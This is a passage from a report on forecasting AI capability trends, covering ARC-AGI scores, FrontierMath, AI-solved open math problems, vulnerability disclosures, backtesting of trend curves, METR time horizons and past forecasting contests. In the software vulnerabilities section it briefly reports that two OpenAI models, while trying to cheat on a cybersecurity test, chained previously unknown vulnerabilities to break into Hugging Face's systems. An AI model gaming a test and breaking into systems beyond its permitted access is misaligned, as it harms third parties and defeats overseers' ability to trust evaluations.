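ARC-AGI-2 tested how far o3's sudden gain would carry over to harder puzzles in the same format. ARC Prize had guessed that o3 might score under 30%. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that it scored 3%. The gain on the first test was real, but it applied to a much narrower range of puzzles than it had appeared to.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
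|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
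| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The midpoint for ARC-AGI-2 comes from DropThe's *Claude Just Beat ChatGPT on Benchmarks* (2026), and ARC Prize verified the 95.8% score. In log-odds, the score rose by 4.3 in the nine months to February 2026 and by 2.3 in the next nine. There could have been a jump between these three points, but they look more like very fast progress that slowed somewhat. Large companies' budgets don't explain all of the progress. Faisal reports that the best score in the annual competition, where entries have to run offline, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

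ARC-AGI-3 had no earlier trend, so its rise cannot be expressed as years of prior progress, but forecasters can compare scores on its two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Buntz (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. This 37-point gap is about five times the gain on the standard setup over the next two months.

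There was an early sign of this in July, when the setup change that OpenAI used to triple GPT-5.6 Sol's score also let the model solve all six levels of one game. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The standard score is fairer for comparing models and drawing a trend, but the adapted score is more useful to a planner who wants to know what a model can already do with a good setup.

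GPT-6 Astra led on this one test, but on an index of many tests run by Artificial Analysis (2026), it scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and only tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### FrontierMath after o3

The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. In log-odds, that is a gain of 3.2 in nine months, compared with 1.8 in the eight months after OpenAI released o3. Progress seems to have sped up, but Epoch AI also corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). If those errors had made a fifth of the old problems impossible to get right, a model that scored 40% would have solved half of the rest, and the gain since then would be 2.8 rather than 3.2.

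Scores also rose on the hardest problems, which Epoch AI calls Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old version in spring 2026. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Contamination could have inflated OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* tested for this. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. In the easier tiers, OpenAI had all the problems but not all the solutions, and the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was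 statistically significant, so the results give no sign that OpenAI's access inflated the scores. The model did find a shortcut to one Tier 4 problem in a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about.

### Open problems in mathematics

FrontierMath problems have known answers. In 2026, AI systems also began to solve problems that nobody had solved, including some of the most famous in mathematics.

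*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest count. It ranks open problems by how often research papers mention them, then records when each was resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the entire period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Ranking by mentions avoids selecting problems because an AI had solved them, though it favours problems in fields with many publications.

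An older estimate allows a rough check. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures from Wikipedia and found that they were resolved with a half-life of about 100 years, so half of any group would still be open after a century. At that rate, about 21 of 100 problems would be resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, which is consistent with the newer count. Resolving 32 would take 56 years, so the wave of 2026 was a jump of about 55 years by the years-early formula.

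The largest batch came on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried, and another 27% as solutions to special cases. For 42% of the 372, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others.

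The average result took about three hours of the kind of computing that ChatGPT's paying users get, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Almost all the results came from one AI agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The problems came from most areas of mathematics, and only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which are sometimes easier for a machine to find than general proofs. Djbinder found a similar share of counterexamples among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, slightly below the share among human results over the past decade. The gain therefore extended across the field, not just to one convenient type of problem.

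Two of the year's results concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with heavy help from AI that the equations can produce infinite speeds even without an outside force.

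Alpöge also proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis says where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge announced the proof on November 20 in four pages, alongside a 17-million-line Lean proof. These proofs are weaker evidence than the October batch of what machines can do by themselves, because expert mathematicians worked on them.

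### A jump, or a steady rise past the level of open problems

A count of solved problems can jump even when ability grows smoothly. A proof with a gap in it doesn't settle a problem, so "solved" is a threshold score. Open problems have also accumulated for decades, and there are too few human mathematicians to try thousands of them in a week. Once a model can solve some of them for a few hundred dollars each, a company can try that many, and all the problems within the model's ability are solved at nearly the same time.

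Steady progress at the rate seen on FrontierMath could explain the October results without a separate jump in ability. Suppose that, late in 2025, the best model would have made progress on 0.4% of OpenAI's 4,000 problems, or 16 of them (an invented starting figure). If its log-odds on those problems then rose by 3.2, as they did on FrontierMath, the share would reach about 9%, or 345 problems. OpenAI's model made progress on 372. The calculation assumes that a given improvement raises the log-odds on open problems as much as on FrontierMath, which nobody has tested.

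The order of events also suggests a rising level of performance. Researchers were already settling many of the lesser-known problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on a public list of these changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although some had been solved years earlier, unnoticed. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks. A few days later, OpenAI announced solutions, for under $2,000 each, to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

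The October batch included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, and OpenAI's model proved that none has real part greater than 7/8. Until then, nobody had ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width. The full proof followed six weeks later.

It still felt sudden to many mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered the 7/8 result "complete science fiction". In the same collection, Roman Sauer wrote that he recognised a trick from his own paper with Sabine Braun in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A model that knows the methods of every field and can try them on every problem may solve many that experts had failed to solve only because they had never connected them with the right tool.

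Not every record of solved problems shows the wave. Willems, who tracks the list of Erdős problems, found only one change to "resolved" in the 38 days before October 17, a period that includes OpenAI's release. Counts like this lag behind new solutions because volunteers have to check each one and update the list. The problems still on the list may also be harder than those already solved.

A steady rise in ability seems better supported than a one-off jump, although the rise was probably faster in 2026 than in 2025. Later attempts on the same 4,000 problems would be a good test. If ability keeps rising at the FrontierMath rate, models should make progress on well over half of them by the summer of 2027. If the 372 were instead a one-off success by one unusually good model, progress on the remaining problems should stall.

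### Software vulnerabilities

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws in software without human help. It gave selected companies early access so that they could repair their products. In June, 21 large software makers and open-source projects disclosed about 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity in a public register, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the announcement, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI later revised the June figure to 1,550 and the earlier record from 440 to 490, which lowers the multiple to just over three. July's total was about 2,500, or five times the earlier record.

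These figures depend on how people used the models as well as on what the models could do. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in computing credits for the search, so companies looked much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might also have found many of the flaws. To separate ability from use, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index. Most of the tests measure whether a model can exploit a flaw once someone has pointed it out. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was about 3 months ahead.

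A jump of seven months is tiny beside those that AI Impacts counted, but the trend in the cybersecurity index only began in early 2025, so the jump equals nearly half of the progress recorded before it. The evidence is less clear for finding flaws, the skill that the disclosure counts reflect. No test of that skill was hard enough to separate the best models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from it. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged more accurately which flaws were serious. These improvements could considerably increase the number of disclosures,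 because people have to check every report.

An incident in July gave more direct evidence of ability. While trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The disclosure record also looks less like a spike when viewed over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives monthly totals for all organisations and all levels of severity. The monthly average grew from about 2,360 in 2023 to about 3,980 in 2025, or 30% a year. The table compares later months with that trend.

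| Month in 2026 | Expected from the trend | Disclosed | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 5,100 | 7,815 | 1.6 |
| November | 5,700 | 17,223 | 4.2 |

On a straight-line trend, the two months would be about 4 and 15 years early. With either trend, the lead more than doubled in five months, which indicates a change of pace rather than a single jump. Disclosures fell slightly in April, the month of the announcement, then rose every month until November, though the last rise was only about 1%. Either the easier flaws were running out or organisations couldn't check and publish reports any faster, but we can't tell which from the totals alone.

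## Extending the recent trend and testing it

Judging how early the software disclosures came required choosing a curve, and so does extending a trend. Forecasters must also choose which record to use and how far back to start. A backtest makes these choices less arbitrary. The forecaster fits a rule to early data, tests its predictions against later data not used in the fit, and repeats this for as many dates as the record allows.

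### A backtest step by step

The table shows an invented index with a new score every six months. From the fifth score onwards, two forecasters each fit a straight line and predict the next score. One uses all the earlier scores and the other uses only the last four.

| Score number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 100 | 103 | 107 | 110 | 113 | 120 | 126 | 133 |
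| Forecast from all earlier scores | – | – | – | – | 113.5 | 116.5 | 122.1 | 128.1 |
| Forecast from the last four | – | – | – | – | 113.5 | 116.5 | 123.0 | 131.0 |

The pace roughly doubled after the fifth score, and both forecasters missed the sixth by 3.5 points. The first forecaster, who used the long window, then missed by 3.9 and 4.9 points because the old scores kept flattening the line. The second, who used the short window, missed by 3.0 and 2.0. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 3.6 points for the first forecaster and 2.5 for the second.

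The short window gives a forecast of 139.5 for the ninth score. The typical backtest error is 2.5 points, and allowing twice that on either side gives a range of 134.5 to 144.5. This is much wider than the margin of about a point suggested by the line's fit, which is within 0.3 points of all four scores behind it. The range may still be too narrow, since it rests on only four backtest errors, three of which were in the same direction.

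When the pace is steady, a short window makes the estimated slope less reliable. If every score contains the same amount of random error, a slope from four scores is about three times as uncertain as a slope from eight. A longer window reduces the effect of noise, but the forecaster will be slower to notice a change in pace.

The range also applies only to forecasts six months ahead. The range for a two-year forecast has to be based on errors from two-year backtests, and the eight scores in the table are enough for only one. In that backtest, a line through the first four scores predicts 123.7 for the eighth, which is 9.3 points too low.

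### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports backtests on four records. The first two are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third is an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath, and the fourth comes from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each record.

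| Curve | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Stays constant |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning models and other models | Can change once, with or without a jump |
| One line, or two that meet at a break chosen from the data | Can change once, without a jump |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
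| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a definite date |

Each backtest began with at least four or five data points, then added one at a time. Epoch AI measured the errors over several periods of up to a year, but decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. Longer forecasts would have been a harder test, but the records were too short to run many of them.

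The researchers also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another filled in a value for every day between record-setting releases, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

The two separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the capabilities index, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started above the other models' trend and then improved two to three times as fast. This counts against a single bump, a possibility Redwood Research had considered in August 2025.

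WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. However, the record included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. *WeirdML time horizons* converts the benchmark's results into task lengths, using language models' estimates of how long people would need for each task. It also finds that one curve fits well, with task lengths doubling about every five months from June 2023 to February 2026, but it is not independent evidence because it uses the same benchmark.

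The three records that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that performance on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

The two-line curve also benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI chose it in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had arrived and mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a line to reasoning models, because OpenAI had not yet released one. The backtest supports using the newer line for the next six months, but it doesn't show that a forecaster could have predicted the switch.

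### Why the tests could not identify the right curve

On each record, several of the other accelerating curves did almost as well as the two lines. To test the ranking, Epoch AI removed one release at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions, and compared the curves again. The researchers counted a curve among the best if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. These curves varied too much for them to give a precise growth rate.

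Accelerating curves can nearly coincide over the available data and for some time afterwards. The three invented curves below all pass through 100 at the start, 112 after a year and a half and 130 after three years, when the data end.

| Time after the data end | Quadratic | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 137.3 | 137.8 | 138.2 |
| 1 year | 145.3 | 146.8 | 148.0 |
| 2 years | 163.3 | 168.7 | 175.0 |
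| 3 years | 184.0 | 197.5 | 220.0 |
| 6 years | 262.0 | 349.4 | infinite |

After half a year, less than one point separates the forecasts. Measurement error on the real index is larger than that, since GPT-5 scored about three points above o3 and their uncertainty ranges still overlapped. We therefore can't tell from a six-month test which curve is right, even though the forecasts differ enormously after six years. None of the eight curves Epoch AI compared levels off, so the comparison did not test a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that eventually reaches a plateau.

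Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. On METR's chart, for example, steady exponential growth in hours is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Someone who values each added hour equally would call this acceleration, while someone who values each doubling equally would call it constant progress. A backtest can show which curve predicts a given measure, but not that a constant pace on that measure means a constant pace in ability.

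### How the window changes the trend in time horizons

METR's first estimate, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at 3.6 months. With a doubling time of T months, a horizon grows in one year by a factor of

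2^(12 / T)

The time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, grows by an estimated factor of 3.3 a year at the older pace and 10 at the newer one. Starting from one hour, it would reach 3.3 hours after a year at the older pace, or 10 hours at the newer one. After two years, it would reach about 11 or 100 hours. One year of progress at the newer pace equals nearly two years at the older pace.

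Much of this difference comes from the period used to fit the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times for three starting dates on both its original tasks and a revised set. The growth factors below follow from those doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth in a year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
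| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023 on the revised tasks, so the longest trend combines old estimates for those models with new estimates for the rest.

The next release provided a small test of these rates. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the revised tasks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months later. Extending the three trends from Opus 4.5 gives forecasts of 7.0, 8.0 and 9.6 hours for the new model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports that METR's estimate was about 12 hours, which is closest to the forecast from the shortest window. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three forecasts, so the measurement was too imprecise to show which window was best.

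### How new tasks changed the measurement

The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do most of METR's tasks. To find a 50% time horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half the time. If nearly all the tasks are easier than that, the estimate depends on a few long tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the fitting method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected early models less.

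The January revision enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This made the horizon estimates for strong models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

The revision also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A forecaster who combined old scores for early models with new scores for recent ones could mistake part of the revision's effect for faster progress.

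The November update added tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The longer tasks allow METR to keep measuring horizons as models improve, while the judgement tasks test whether progress on work that software can check carries over to work that it can't.

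The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every horizon is too short by the same factor, correcting the error moves the whole line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

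An error that grows with task length would change the slope. One such error would arise if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. Suppose typical people would need twice the recorded time for tasks of many hours, while the times for short tasks are right. A measured rise from 5 minutes to 10 hours (6.9 doublings) would then be a true rise from 5 minutes to 20 hours (7.9 doublings), and the true doubling time would be about an eighth shorter than the measured one.

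### Linking benchmarks into one index

Combining benchmarks is another way to get a longer record. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including only models with results on at least four benchmarks. They set the scale by fixing the WinoGrande benchmark at a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1.

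Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark make it possible to compare the difficulty of the two. Suppose two benchmarks each have a steepness of 1. An old model scores 27% on the first, so its capability is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty. A later model scores 73% on the first, one unit above its difficulty, and 27% on the second, one unit below. The second benchmark is therefore two units harder than the first. If a new model then scores 73% on the second, it is four units more capable than the old model, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The method also predicts that the old model would score about 5% on the harder benchmark.

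The link between two benchmarks is weak if few models have been run on both or if their scores are close to 0 or 100%. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because most models had scored near zero on them.

On their scale, the best capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One year's rise was about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line for three years, to October 2028, added about 1.65 units. The researchers then converted the result into a 50% time horizon using the formula

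horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Extending the trend gave a projection of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper end is about 11.5 times the lower end, and uncertainty about the yearly rate alone would produce almost exactly that ratio. Over three years, the range of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year becomes a difference of 0.66 units, which the formula converts to a factor of 11.4. The interval therefore appears to assume that the pace stays constant and that the conversion is right.

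Ho and colleagues call this a naive forecast because it ignores what drives the trend. The forecast would be too high if growth in computing power slowed, and too low if AI systems began to speed up AI research. The conversion came from models with horizons of at most a few hours, and nobody had tested it on tasks lasting weeks.

Data from real work suggest that such conversions can be far off. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that 80% time horizons calculated from capabilities-index scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a lag of a year and a half at METR's latest pace. The gap also grew between June and October 2026, so the lag would probably be longer. METR's measurements could still be right, because work inside a company is messier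 than a benchmark task, but a forecast of benchmark performance needs a large and uncertain correction before it applies to real research.

The researchers also backtested their index. They deliberately chose a difficult cutoff, September 2024, just before the first reasoning model was released. A line fitted to the frontier record up to then slightly underestimated the following year. When they fitted two joined lines to the full record, the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, with the break in April 2024. That is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so if reasoning models caused the acceleration, the fit dated it too early.

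### What the public evidence leaves out

To predict what would happen if computing power grew more slowly, forecasters need records of both computing power and performance for the same systems. Costa (2026) audited public evidence up to 12 August 2026 in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* and found that such records are rare. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the records could not support the forecast.

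Of the 62 systems in the audit, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had compute estimates but no horizon. Among the 27 closed systems, 26 had horizons but only eight had compute estimates, and none of the 2026 releases was among those eight. Companies decide what to disclose, so the data are not missing at random. A line fitted to the seven systems with both figures might not hold for the newest systems, which matter most for a forecast.

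Costa also examined how well scores carry over when a benchmark changes. Across seven systems with results on both of METR's task sets, each doubling on the original set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the revised one. If one model's horizon was eight times another's on the original tasks, it would be about 12 times as long on the revised tasks. The 95% interval ran from 1.02 to 1.39 doublings, so the revised tasks could stretch the gaps between models very little or a great deal. Reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems.

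The second comparison used six systems with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, a gap between two systems on MMLU corresponded to nearly the same gap on MMLU-Pro. In percentages, the gap grew by about a third, and in logarithms of the score it roughly doubled. Whether the gap between a weak and a strong model looks larger on the new test therefore depends on the scale the forecaster chooses.

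Much of the evidence also comes from one source, METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). These seem to be a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, both calculated from the same attempts at the same tasks. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%. Costa chose the systems partly to study the link between computing power and performance, so neither percentage describes AI evaluation in general. But agreement among forecasts that all start from METR's chart adds little evidence, because an error in the tasks would affect all of them.

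### How far ahead a fitted trend is useful

A fitted trend works best on a broad index and over a few months, when the plausible curves still give nearly the same forecast. The choice of index can still matter. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on trend in Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two. A reader replied that both results came from Anthropic's data, which the outside estimate had only converted to Epoch AI's scale to compare the model with other companies' models. Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the index, so the same model could be a large step for Anthropic but an ordinary advance in the best score across all companies.

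A forecaster should allow for a jump and can estimate its probability from past records. Seventeen models took the lead on Epoch AI's index between March 2024 and June 2026, or about four every six months. If at most one record in fifty is ten times the usual size, as Erdil and Sevilla estimate, the chance of at least one such jump in the next four records is at most about 8% (1 − 0.98⁴). Their rate comes from individual benchmarks and is probably too high for a broad index, where each test has less influence. This calculation gives the probability of a jump within a period, but the trend can't be used to predict which release will bring it.

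A change of pace is easier to recognise after it starts, though recognition takes time and false alarms are common. Ho and colleagues created artificial records in which the pace of progress doubled, and their method usually detected the change within two to three months when the noise was moderate and every model sped up. But in records with no change at all, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the pace has doubled, and that the method detects 90% of real changes (both figures are invented). After an alarm, the probability is

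0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 37%

The alarm nearly doubles the forecaster's estimated probability of a real change, but a false alarm is still more likely. Evidence about causes can help distinguish real changes from false alarms. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic put the company's progress at about twice its historical rate. Without such evidence, a forecaster can extend the faster trend for another six months, but should give a date several years away only as a wide range.

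## How well past forecasts did

Forecasts published in advance can't benefit from hindsight, as backtests can. Scoring a forecast requires the question, the date, the predicted value, the range around it and the result. The range matters because, over many forecasts, about 80% of results should fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals. It also helps to know whether the forecaster extended a trend or relied on judgement, though many did some of both.

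### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The entrants used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared their first forecasts with the results.

The biggest miss was on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. The best score was 6.9% when the forecasting contest began, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in a result published the day the forecasts fell due. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was also somewhat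 faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but slower on recognising images altered to fool the program.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but does not explain the MATH miss. Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, thought that 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, for a separate forecast without the limit. They gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

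Forecasters had little trend to extend, because researchers had tried only a few models on MATH. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested using the early records of other benchmarks as a reference class. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same gain as on MATH. The reader picked this case after the MATH result was known, but a forecaster who had looked at several such records in 2021 would probably have given a wider range.

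In July 2022 Steinhardt made forecasts for June 2023, combining past rates of progress with a list of specific improvements he expected. He scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, was at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. When he checked his reasoning, he found he had listed most of the right causes of progress on MATH but had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's entrants again put MMLU far too low. Their median had been 72.5% when Steinhardt pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give about 74%.

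### The tournament and two simple rules

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

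| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results count as fewer than four separate surprises, because better language models caused all of them. The participants also made large errors in the opposite direction, overestimating progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the specialists' median was 60 times.

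Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. The tournament is a rare direct comparison of trends with judgement. However, the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would have failed on all four AI results above.

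### The Olympiad odds

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, expects more sudden gains. They looked for a near-term question they disagreed on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would earn a gold medal between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

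In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), prediction markets had given a low probability to an AI gold that year. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, and Christiano accepted that AI had reached gold.

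The result was twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's, so it doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had found the two equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky two to one, and someone who had given him a 30% chance of being right should now give him 46%. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by a factor of only 0.92 / 0.84, or 1.1. The tournament's superforecasters did worse than both. They gave the result a 2.3% chance, so it favours Yudkowsky over them by a factor of seven and Christiano over them by a factor of three and a half.

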